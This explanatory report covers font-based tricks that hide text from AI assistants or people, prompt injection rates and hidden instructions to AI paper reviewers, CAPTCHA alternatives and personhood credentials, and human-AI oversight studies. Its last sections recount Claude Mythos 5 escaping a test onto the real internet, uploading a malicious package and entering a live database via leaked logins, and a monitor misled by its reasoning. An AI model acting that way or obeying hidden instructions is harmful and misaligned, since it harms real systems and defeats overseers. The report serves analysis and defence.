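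The agents could therefore have read "Maryland" if they had looked at the page. Tritium suggests that they avoid this extra work when the stored text seems sensible. That fits the results, though Tritium did not test it separately. It also implies that better vision alone will not solve the problem, because a model that reads only the stored text would make the same mistake no matter how well it could read the page.

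The security company LayerX used a font to hide dangerous instructions from AI assistants while displaying them to people. Its test page showed visitors commands that would give an attacker control of their computer. The page's stored text was mostly a harmless story about a video game, plus a passage that looked like random characters. In December 2025, LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe. None noticed the problem.

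LayerX concludes that the method can compromise every AI system on the market, but it tested only one page, and only on assistants that read a page's code without displaying it. An agent that works from screenshots would at least have received the commands.

Most of the companies did not accept this as a security flaw. Five of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, closed LayerX's report within three days. Google first gave it high priority, then closed it about six weeks later because the attack depended too much on persuading the user. Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, fully addressed the problem.

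The companies have a point, because the page cannot do anything until the user runs the commands. But a cautious user might first ask an assistant whether the commands are safe. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) gives an example in which the assistant says yes because it has not read the whole page. This false reassurance leaves the user worse off than if they had not asked.

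### Text that only machines read

Fonts can also create the reverse gap, where the machine reads something the person does not. Attackers use this for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material a model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. The person sees an ordinary page and has no reason to suspect hidden instructions.

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions hidden with altered fonts in PDFs and web pages that models were then asked about. The instructions were to repeat a company's slogan or push a political view. In PDFs, the slogan instruction worked 70.0% of the time and the political one 63.3%. The rates were lower on web pages, at 46.7% and 20.0%, and the researchers suspect that the surrounding page code interfered.

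The study also tested whether a hidden instruction could make Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had access to an email account, send private details from the conversation to a stranger. This sometimes worked, depending on how sensitive the details were and how the instruction was worded. The models in the study, which included GPT-4.1 and several from the Claude 3 family, are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

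Hidden instructions could also influence decisions about other people's work. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers in which an instruction to the reviewer appeared on the page as something harmless, such as a copyright notice. A human editor checking the same paper would see only the notice.

Programmers faced a similar problem without AI. *Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, showed that source code can appear on screen in one order while the compiler, the program that turns code into working software, processes it in another. A human reviewer can therefore approve one program while the computer runs another. The method worked in C, Java, Python and several other languages.

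Better machine vision will not close a reverse gap, where the model reads something that the person misses. A model could help by checking what the user can see and reporting any difference from what it reads. Until models do this, reading more hidden text only exposes them to more instructions they have to resist.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to read a document twice, once from the stored text and once from a picture of the displayed page, and compare the results. LayerX recommends this for AI assistants. It would catch a page whose two versions have little in common, whether the hidden text is meant for people or for machines.

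Small differences are harder to catch because OCR also makes mistakes. Tesseract got 2.3% of characters wrong on the plain university assignments described earlier. At that rate, it would make about 230 errors in a 10,000-character contract, while changing "Maryland" to "Delaware" adds at most eight. A checker could look for places where the two versions contain different real words, since ordinary OCR errors often produce nonsense. It would still have to handle pictures that fool OCR and text like Decoy Font that people can read in two ways.

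Tritium defends against this by checking the font instead of the document. Its software draws the letters and digits of an embedded font, runs OCR on them, and treats any mismatch as a warning. This takes much less work than reading a long contract, and legitimate fonts can stay in the document, so the page numbers lawyers rely on don't change. But the prototype covers only unaccented letters and digits, and Tritium acknowledges that it cannot guarantee detection. An unusual but legitimate font could also trigger a false alarm.

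An assistant that can't view the displayed page can at least say so. LayerX recommends that such an assistant avoid telling users that a page is safe. Giving this warning takes almost no effort, but a user who sees it on every page may learn to ignore it.

Normalising characters helps against simpler disguises. Before a filter reads a message, software replaces unusual versions of a letter with the standard one and removes or flags invisible characters. It turns the wide letters used in Japanese typesetting into ordinary Latin ones, for example. But normalisation cannot detect an altered font, because the stored characters are already ordinary, and it cannot restore a message that depends on layout. Removing too much also damages legitimate writing. The invisible characters used in the source-code attack exist so that right-to-left scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew can share a line with English.

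To counter disguised requests, Wei and colleagues proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A weak filter cannot flag an encoded request that it cannot read, however well its designers have defined what is forbidden. Filtering the model's answers gives some extra protection, because a harmful answer in plain English is recognisable even if the request was not, but this fails if the answer is encoded too.

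Moderation needs a different standard because the final reader is a person. A social network's filter has to detect what its users notice, even if the strongest available model cannot. In late 2026, words hidden in pictures were still difficult to detect, and trying several versions of every picture makes each check more expensive. A website could save money by running the full check only on suspicious posts, but then a cheaper filter has to pick those out, and an attacker only needs to fool that filter.

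## How can people prove they are human when puzzles fail?

A CAPTCHA tests what a visitor can do. A website can also look at how the visitor behaves, check what device they are using, or ask another organisation to vouch for them. These methods don't depend on people seeing things that AI misses, so better machine vision doesn't directly defeat them. But most of them don't directly show that a person is present, and some reveal much more about the visitor than a puzzle does.

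| Method | What it shows | Who receives the result | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour scoring | The visitor types, clicks and browses like a person | The website and the scoring company | Typing and movement patterns, network address, sometimes browsing history |
| Device attestation | A genuine device is running approved software | The website, often through the manufacturer | The kind of device and software |
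| Anonymous token | Someone passed an earlier check | Any website that trusts the issuer | Often the issuer's name |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a distinct person to the issuer | The website | A pseudonym for that website only |
| World ID | The holder's irises match nobody already enrolled | World at enrolment, websites later | Iris scans to World, a pseudonym to websites |
| Identity check | A person matches an official document | The office or company doing the check | Name, date of birth, photograph |

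hCaptcha (2026), a company that sells puzzles, argues that they are still useful because they slow attackers down and make attacks more expensive. The company has a financial interest in this view, but the solving costs described earlier support the argument somewhat.

### Behaviour scoring

To score behaviour, a web page loads a small program that records the timing of key presses, the path of the pointer and how the visitor scrolls. A scoring service combines these records with the visitor's network address and browser details to estimate how likely the visitor is to be a bot. The website chooses the score at which it blocks someone or asks for another check. According to Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, Google claims that reCAPTCHA v3 also uses browsing history.

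Bots often type at an unnaturally even pace and never go back to correct anything. The process checks in *HLL*, described earlier, looked for similar regularities in pointer movements. Precursor, a newer tool from Cloudflare, monitors a visitor's whole session instead of a single moment, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Cloudflare gets more evidence this way, but it also records more about people who have done nothing suspicious.

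In October 2026, the company Proof of Human compared several detection services, including its own. hCaptcha caught 0% to 16% of the runs by three AI agents, depending on the agent, and Cloudflare's Turnstile caught none. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 caught 72% to 100% of them, but it missed one disguised scripted bot every time. The samples were small, and Proof of Human sells bot detection, so it benefits when its competitors do badly.

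An earlier comparison ranked the services differently. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five services on 150 automated sessions each, using three kinds of bot and five tasks, such as signing up for an account. Roundtable's own product, also called Proof of Human, did best, catching about 87% of the sessions. reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha came next, and the weakest service caught 33%.

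hCaptcha did well there partly because of how Roundtable counted. The service sometimes shows a puzzle when it suspects a bot, and Roundtable recorded a success unless an AI agent solved it. Many agents refused to try, although most could solve the puzzles easily when they did. A different counting rule could therefore explain much of hCaptcha's worse result in October, but so could newer agents.

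*FP-Agent* (2026) found a similar weakness in Cloudflare's detection, which caught only one of seven AI browsing agents in a case study. The paper's behaviour-based method detected all seven, but it may miss agents outside the study. Cloudflare's detection may also have been working as intended, since a service that looks for abuse may have no reason to stop a single agent filling in a form.

Roundtable did not measure how often any service flagged real people, so a service that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. A service that wrongly flagged 2% of people would inconvenience 20,000 out of every million human visitors. Some groups, such as people whose disability affects how they type or move a mouse, would probably be affected more than others.

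People who protect their privacy also face more checks, because hiding from tracking makes them look more like bots. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, explains that private browsing and VPNs (services that hide a user's network address) remove the signals that detection systems rely on.

### Checking the device

Device attestation relies on a secret key that a manufacturer builds into a phone or computer. When a website requests proof, protected code on the device checks which software is running and signs a statement with the key. A valid signature shows that the device is genuine and runs software the manufacturer has approved, but not who is using it or whether anyone is, so an agent running on an approved phone could pass.

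Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have told websites about the visitor's browser, operating system and device. Mozilla objected that websites could then admit only browsers on an approved list, which would make it almost impossible to launch a new browser. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023.

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, reveal less. Engineers from Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare had described the idea in *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021) as a way for a service to limit access without tracking anyone's identity. Apple vouches for the device, a separate company issues the token, and the website sees only the token. This protects the user as long as Apple and the issuer don't combine their records.

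Mozilla accepts that these tokens have privacy benefits, but objects to making web access depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. Someone with an old phone, or a phone running software they installed themselves, would fail the check despite being human.

### Tokens that hide their holder

Privacy Pass began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the anonymous Tor network repeated CAPTCHAs. A person passes a check once and receives several tokens. Later, the person's browser can give a website one of these tokens so that the person doesn't have to solve another puzzle. The website can verify that the token is genuine, but neither the website nor the issuer can identify who received it.

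One version does this with a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it. In an example with small numbers, every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret.

1. The browser picks a token, 19, and a random number, 2. It calculates 19 × 2³ = 152, which leaves a remainder of 20, and sends 20 to the issuer.
2. The issuer confirms that the visitor has passed the check. It signs by calculating 20⁷, which leaves 26, and sends 26 back.
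3. The browser divides by its random number and gets 26 ÷ 2 = 13. It now has the token 19 and the signature 13.
4. Days later, the browser shows both numbers to a website. The website calculates 13³ = 2,197, which leaves 19, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw only 20 and 26. A browser with the token 5 and the random number 16 would also have sent 20, so the issuer cannot tell which token it signed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token first to prevent forgery.

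Cloudflare handles billions of such tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' network addresses, according to its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). The company acknowledges that network addresses, cookies and timing can still connect a person's visits, even though the tokens cannot.

A token is also only as reliable as the check used to issue it. If an agent can solve the CAPTCHA, it can collect the tokens too. And if someone receives 100 tokens and starts misusing them after the second, the issuer has no good way to cancel the other 98.

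### Limiting visitors without identifying them

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. According to Mozilla's description of the design, a person who pays for a VPN would use it as follows:

1. The VPN company gives the customer's browser a few anonymous tokens.
2. The customer visits a news site. The browser exchanges a token for a credential that contains a hidden counter. The site learns that a company it trusts issued the token, but not which one.
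3. On later visits, the site learns only whether the counter is high enough. It can raise the counter when the visitor behaves well and lower it when they don't.
4. If the visitor starts copying thousands of pages, the site can refuse to renew the credential.

Cloudflare says these tokens would prove that "a human is in the loop", but the design supports a weaker claim. A token from a VPN company shows that somebody paid for a subscription, and a program could use it while that person was asleep. Mozilla says it aims to limit how much each visitor can do, which doesn't require knowing whether the visitor is human.

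A limit like this works only if new identities are hard to get. Mozilla describes email addresses and phone numbers as naturally scarce, but *Problems*, an unsigned page on proof of personhood, says they are not. The disagreement matters because a site can't see which company vouched for a newcomer, so it has to give all newcomers the same access. If it trusts both a bank and a free email service, an attacker will use the email service. Mozilla acknowledges that sites would have to base the starting limit on the weakest source they accept.

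PACT was still not live on July 31, 2026, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). Mozilla says the design still needs thorough privacy and security analysis.

### One credential per person

A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out two requirements in *Personhood credentials* (2024). The issuer must give each person at most one credential. The holder must also be able to use it on different websites without anyone connecting those visits, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

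These requirements seem to conflict, since enforcing a limit usually means recognising people. One solution is to keep a secret number on the holder's phone and combine it with the address of each website:

pseudonym = *f*(secret, website)

The function *f* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work out the secret from the result. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential and reveals nothing else. If someone tries to open a second account on a forum, their phone produces the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse the account. A shop would receive a different pseudonym for that person, so it couldn't use the pseudonyms to match its records with the forum's.

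The limit applies to each issuer separately. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, someone with all three can open three accounts. That still severely restricts a spammer who wants thousands. Relying on a single issuer would close this loophole, but it would also let one organisation decide who counts as a person online.

### Iris scans and identity documents

The best-known attempt at a worldwide credential is World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity. A person visits an Orb, a device that photographs their eyes, and software turns their iris patterns into a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person's phone receives a credential. Websites can check the credential without receiving the iris code.

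A system that enrols millions of people needs an extremely accurate way to tell them apart, because it must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If each comparison has a chance *q* of a false match and *N* people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*. With one false match per billion comparisons and 20 million people, that chance is about 2%. World uses irises because they distinguish people more reliably than faces do.

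World's app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. People without an Orb nearby can therefore download the app but can't get Proof of Human.

The same month, World announced a package for banks that covers transactions, customer requests and video calls. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reports that the package combines the app with a check for Zoom calls and a tool for AI agents. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that it also uses liveness checks, which test whether a camera is filming a live person.

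Biometric enrolment has met strong opposition. Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises, to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025. Cryptography can hide a person's identity from websites, but people still have to trust whoever operates the scanner. If their iris data is stolen, they can't easily replace it as they would a password.

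Governments already know who most of their citizens are, so they could issue personhood credentials without scanning anyone's eyes. An official would check the applicant against a passport or birth record and issue the credential in person. This is much stronger than a remote check because someone who is present in an office can't be a generated video. Many companies instead ask customers for a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. *Problems* says that AI can now pass these remote checks, and that they collect more information than a website needs to confirm that someone is a person.

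In-person checks exclude people too. The World Bank estimates that hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity. Others live far from a government office. Some people have good reason not to tell their government which online services they use. A well-designed credential would hide this from the government that issued it, but users would have to trust that the government had built it that way.

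### Lending, selling and handing over

A credential shows that an enrolled person received it, but not that the same person is using it now. Chong makes this objection to Privacy Pass, whose users can give their tokens to AI agents. Removing the tokens' anonymity would make sharing easier to detect, but would also let websites track users.

Limiting how many accounts each person can open makes it expensive for spammers to borrow credentials. At the 0.3 cents per solution described earlier, solving CAPTCHAs for 10,000 fake accounts costs $30. If each account needs a different person's credential, and people rent theirs out for $5, the cost rises to $50,000. Spammers can reduce this cost by using each credential on many websites, because each site receives a different pseudonym. If they use each credential on 50 sites, each account costs 10 cents, which is still more than 30 times the price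 of solving a CAPTCHA.

Issuers could prevent this with a limit that covers all websites, such as a fixed number of tokens per day. A low limit would make lending less profitable but would also block people who browse heavily, while a high one would let an agent work alongside its user.

A website can also ask for a fresh check, such as a fingerprint, before an important action. Burt (2026) reports in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that the company Token introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents in October 2026. Checks like this make it harder to run many accounts at once. If a check takes five seconds and each account needs 20 a day, someone who lends out their identity for 50 accounts would spend 83 minutes a day approving actions, while someone with one agent would spend less than two.

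But a willing lender can still provide the fingerprint, and someone who approves every request without reading it adds little protection. A check also can't show who did the work, since a student can unlock an exam with a fingerprint and then copy the answers from a chatbot.

People might be less willing to lend a credential that also opened their bank account or medical records. But stealing it would then be more profitable, and losing it would cause far more harm. Combining these uses in one credential would also make it harder for people to refuse a website that asked for it.

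The harm from lending credentials depends on what the website is trying to protect. If the problem is a flood of requests, Mozilla's approach can work, because an agent with a borrowed credential still has to stay within one person's limit. Surveys, votes and dating sites need a person's own answers, so even a single undisclosed agent is a problem.

### Agents that identify themselves

A website willing to serve some agents can ask them to identify themselves. With Web Bot Auth, a company publishes a verification key and signs each of its bots' requests with a matching secret key. Cloudflare says OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests from their platforms this way. The website can learn from a valid signature which company operates the agent, but not which person the agent is working for or what that person has allowed.

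Payment companies are working on that second problem. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed permission applies only to a specific transaction, so an agent can't use permission to buy one train ticket to buy another. Visa has a protocol that identifies agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have a checkout protocol.

Permission can also cover a series of actions. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user named Alice signs a credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 and expires at a set time. The credential names both Alice and the agent, so another agent can't simply use it. This is safer than giving an agent a password, which usually lets it do everything its owner can.

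The system becomes harder to check when one agent passes work to another. Suppose Alice lets her assistant spend $500 on a trip, and the assistant lets a booking agent spend $300 of that on the hotel. Each agent should be able to pass on only part of its own permission, and the hotel has to verify the whole chain of permissions back to Alice. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) reported that no deployed standard could do this.

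Identification helps only if agents have a reason to use it. If a website blocks every agent that identifies itself but misses those that don't, it rewards concealment. Hidden agents also make bot traffic hard to measure. Cloudflare estimates that bots make about 57% of web requests, but detection systems count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026), so the true share could be higher.

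### Should websites admit a user's agent?

The case for admitting agents starts from the browser, which has always acted for its user. *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), a note from the web standards organisation W3C, argues that such software should put its user first when interests conflict. The note covers browsers and other software that acts on web content for a person. It is not binding, and W3C's members have not endorsed it.

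*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a narrower rule. Account holders could let an agent use their existing accounts if they could withdraw permission at any time and the agent acted openly in their name. The agent could do only what its user was already entitled to do. The rule would not create a general right to copy websites automatically. It would matter most to people who find websites hard to use, such as a blind person whose agent reads and fills in forms.

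Websites have reasonable objections to AI agents. Many fund free articles with advertising, which an agent may never display. Cloudflare says a publisher can't tell whether an agent is preparing a summary for one reader or collecting text to train a model for millions. Shops may also lose the chance to recommend other products. Proving that a person is present would not settle these complaints, which are about money and the use of content. Charging for automated access or limiting copying would address them more directly.

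In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and that Perplexity had ignored its demands to stop. Perplexity argued that customers should be free to choose an assistant. Part of the dispute is therefore whether the customer's permission is enough when the website has refused its own.

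### Who decides which proofs count?

Cloudflare says the web can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. On today's open web, visitors can stay anonymous, but anyone a site blocks can return under a new identity. Requiring a login makes visitors accountable by identifying them. Keeping them both anonymous and accountable requires someone to make and enforce rules about who may issue credentials and what happens when an issuer is careless.

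PACT tries to spread that power by letting each site choose whom to trust. But many small websites would probably accept a large provider's default list, because checking issuers takes work. Mozilla acknowledges the risk of concentration and suggests giving sites combined statistics on how much abuse comes from each issuer's users, which would help new issuers earn trust without exposing individual visitors.

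A credential's purpose can also expand. Cloudflare warns that a system built to prove that someone solved a CAPTCHA could later be used to prove that they own a particular device or have an account with Apple or Google. Each new requirement might be convenient for most visitors and shut out the rest. Cloudflare therefore proposes that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. Compulsory device attestation would fail that test, and so would a compulsory World ID, because people who built their own device and browser would still have to visit an Orb.

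Existing laws address parts of the problem. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in sales and elections, but the ban doesn't give websites a way to detect violations. A 2024 European Union regulation requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets let people prove selected facts, such as their age, without showing a whole document, and the regulation also provides for pseudonyms. A wallet could therefore carry a personhood credential, but it would still need a rule limiting each person to one pseudonym per website, and it would not stop the holder from letting an AI agent use the phone.

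## What changes for human oversight when machines see what people see?

Gaps between human and machine perception have had some benefits for oversight of AI. When people and models misread different things, each can catch the other's mistakes. People can also exchange messages that machines can't read, and a CAPTCHA can delay an AI agent that shouldn't be on a website. All three benefits shrink as machine vision improves, but only the first was worth relying on.

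### Why different mistakes matter

Suppose 1,000 photographs each show a faulty machine part. A model misses 50 of the faults, and a human reviewer misses 100. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the reviewer misses a tenth of the model's 50, so 5 faults (0.5%) escape both. If the reviewer misses everything the model misses, 50 faults (5%) escape both, the same number as without the review.

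Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. The overlap can be expressed as a correlation, φ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. If the model misses a share *p* of the faults and the reviewer misses a share *q*, the share that both miss is:

*pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

| Overlap in errors (φ) | Faults that escape both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 5 |
| 0.41 (people and a model) | 32 |
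| 0.60 (two models) | 44 |
| 0.69 (the most possible here) | 50 |

The values 0.41 and 0.60 come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. People and models both got more than a third of the answers wrong, so applying these correlations to rarer errors is only an illustration. Still, the results suggest that a second model is a weaker check than a person. That fits *Humanity's First Exam*, where people and models found different skills hard, and models from different companies often got the same pictures wrong.

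A better model can leave the human reviewer with nothing to catch without letting more faults through. Suppose the old model missed 50 faults and the reviewer caught 45 of them. If a new model catches those 45 itself but still misses the other 5, the reviewer adds nothing, yet the same 5 faults escape as before. Nobody appears to have made this argument in print.

The reviewer is still useful because a new model can make errors that the old one didn't. GPT-5.5, for example, was far worse than the older GPT-4o at recognising animals drawn in text characters. But a company whose reviewers have caught nothing for a year will be tempted to stop paying them.

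### When a person improves on the model

When a person and a model disagree, the person's answer helps only if there is some way to know which of them to believe. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes one for fact-checking. The researchers had a model with web search check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the model's verdict with the majority verdict of several people.

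This applied to 280 sentences, on which people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Accuracy over all sentences rose from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%, even though people alone scored 80.6%.

Using a model's confidence to decide when to ask a person works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions. It raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a larger gain was possible. But the model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so it was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

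Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, because people were right and a Claude Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions both answered. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human group. Even with the best rule for combining answers in each case, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was higher. The researchers had chosen tasks on which models often failed, so people would probably have less to add on easier tasks.

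When an AI's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, that confidence also helps people decide when to take its advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time. People were more likely to beat both the adviser and their own first answers when the adviser's confidence was a better guide.

### When the model makes the person worse

Showing reviewers a model's answers can weaken the independence that makes them useful. In one of Shi's tests, people saw Claude Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short explanation. On questions the model had got wrong, these people were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people who worked without help. On questions the model had got right, they did 7.3 percentage points better than people without help.

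These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 61.7% with help and 62.5% without it. A company that looked only at the overall score would not see that people with help did worse on unsafe plans for AI agents. They recognised 81.2% of these plans, compared with 89.7% for people without help, so they missed nearly twice as many. The researchers caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused the differences.

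Jain and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on the model when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When people saw only search results and quoted evidence, they used them more sensibly, and combined accuracy reached 91.3%. But this benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the model's. This takes extra time, and they have not tested it on these tasks, but it would at least preserve a record of what reviewers thought independently.

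A team looking for faults doesn't have to choose between a person's answer and a model's, because it can check every fault that either one reports. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers noticed different problems. AI wrote 61% of the comments and did more of the technical checking, while people concentrated on broader concerns. Combining their reports also produces more false alarms. If a person and a model each wrongly flag 5% of sound parts and their errors are unrelated, the team has to recheck 9.75% of those parts.

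These studies mostly concern text, so they are better evidence about review in general than about checking how a model interprets a picture.

### Should overseers use writing that AI can't read?

Mun and Lu designed their fonts to help people hide text from machines. People overseeing an AI system might also want to hide text from it, such as messages about a surprise inspection. Nobody appears to have argued in print that they should rely on a perceptual gap to do this, and there is a strong argument against it.

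In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Replacing a stolen key is much faster than replacing a whole system. Similarly, under the 2003 definition, a CAPTCHA should stay secure even if attackers know how it works.

A font that machines can't read has no key or password that the writer can change. Once someone can decode one message in the font, they can decode others, including old ones.

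Encryption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which means its security depends only on keeping the key secret. Even a model with perfect vision can't understand an encrypted message without the key. But people have to decrypt the message to read it, and encryption doesn't help if the model can see their screen. So they also need to control what the model can access, by using a separate computer or talking in a room without microphones.

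Access controls can fail too, but people can inspect a computer's connections and repair a mistake. Confirming that no model can read a font is much harder. Overseers would have to test every relevant model, including those that companies haven't released, and repeat the tests after every upgrade. The tests would also miss a model that could read the message but gave a wrong answer. An unreadable font might be a harmless extra precaution for a message that matters for only a few minutes, but oversight should not depend on it.

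### Privacy that depended on effort

People have also had some privacy because machines were bad at reading. Suppose an archive contains 10 million handwritten pages. At two minutes a page, a clerk would need about 167 years of full-time work to search it. If using a model cost one cent a page, the same search would cost $100,000. The pages would be no more public than before, but a government or large company could now afford to search them all.

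People in a crowd can also lose their anonymity well before machines see as well as people do. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera system recognises a person only half the time. If that person walks past five cameras and the errors are unrelated, the system will recognise them at least once 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If it also wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000 at each camera, a single camera that sees 50,000 people will produce about 50 false matches. An inaccurate system can therefore threaten strangers as well as the person it is looking for.

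Rules can replace some of the protection that poor machine vision used to provide. Anthropic's ban on Claude naming people in photographs is one example. Such a rule still applies when the next model sees better, but it binds only the companies that adopt it, and someone with a capable open model can ignore it.

### The CAPTCHA that delayed Claude Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 struggled with the CAPTCHA mentioned earlier during a hacking test that went wrong. The model had to break into a fictional company's system and find hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

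The model reached the real internet after about 30 actions and soon decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. It needed an account to do this.

The sign-up page's protection included CAPTCHAs. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model read a text CAPTCHA correctly but then spent hundreds of pages of its 1,022-page transcript on the bot protection. Some puzzles asked for the odd animal out, so the model compared nearly identical crocodiles and looked for a cat among gorillas. Even after it learned to solve them, it often took more than two minutes, and its answers arrived too late. At one point it wondered whether the test was "broken by design", according to a description quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*

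Some news reports made it sound as if the CAPTCHA had kept the model out. In *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, Capelouto (2026) described the model as stumped. InternetUA opened its article by claiming that ordinary bot protection had stopped the model, but reported further down that it got through.

The model published three versions of the package, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that were checking new packages for malware. One of those systems leaked its login details, which the model used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the test ran out of time while the model was preparing another.

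Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems with the removal, but Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, links to an article in the newspaper Der Standard whose title credits someone from Vienna with stopping the software. Both may have played a part.

### Why friction is not a safeguard

The obstacles gave people time to intervene, but nobody was watching. More than 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions came after the model decided to upload the package and before the package was published. A working monitor could have stopped the run at any of them. Anthropic and Irregular learned about the open connection only during a review in July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either. hCaptcha is right that puzzles slow attackers down, but the delay prevents harm only if someone uses it to intervene.

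The bot protection also failed as a warning to the model. The model wrote "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to the upload only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

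An agent can also keep trying until it passes. A puzzle that is hard for a model may also be easy for ordinary software. Pogorelec describes a test in which people have to turn part of a photograph until it fits. A simple script solved all ten puzzles in 0.006 seconds each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and solved seven. How much such a puzzle slows an attacker depends on the tools they use.

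Text CAPTCHAs also inconvenience legitimate users. United Nations University cites Baymard Institute research in which people failed 8.66% of text CAPTCHAs on their first attempt, and nearly 30% when the answers were case-sensitive.

Purpose-built safeguards did better when Anthropic later tested them on the transcript. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters that block hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the run. Anthropic also believes that properly isolating the test from the internet would have prevented the incident. Unlike the CAPTCHA, these measures are meant to stop dangerous actions, and their owners can test and improve them for that purpose.

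### What overseers gain

Better machine vision can also help people oversee AI. A monitor that can read screenshots could catch an agent doing something that its text log doesn't mention, and a moderation system that detects words hidden in images could catch more hateful pictures. No published test appears to measure how much the newest vision models would improve either system.

A monitor that can read everything may still judge badly, though. Anthropic tested another monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged about 50% of the actions when it saw only the user's messages, the actions and their results, but only about 1% when it could also read Mythos 5's written reasoning, which led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Like the people in Jain's study, the monitor did worse when it saw an explanation that favoured the wrong conclusion.

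Hiding the reasoning isn't always better. In another incident, a different Anthropic model also broke into real systems, and the same monitor detected a problem only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it caused. Checking each transcript both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, but it would require more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

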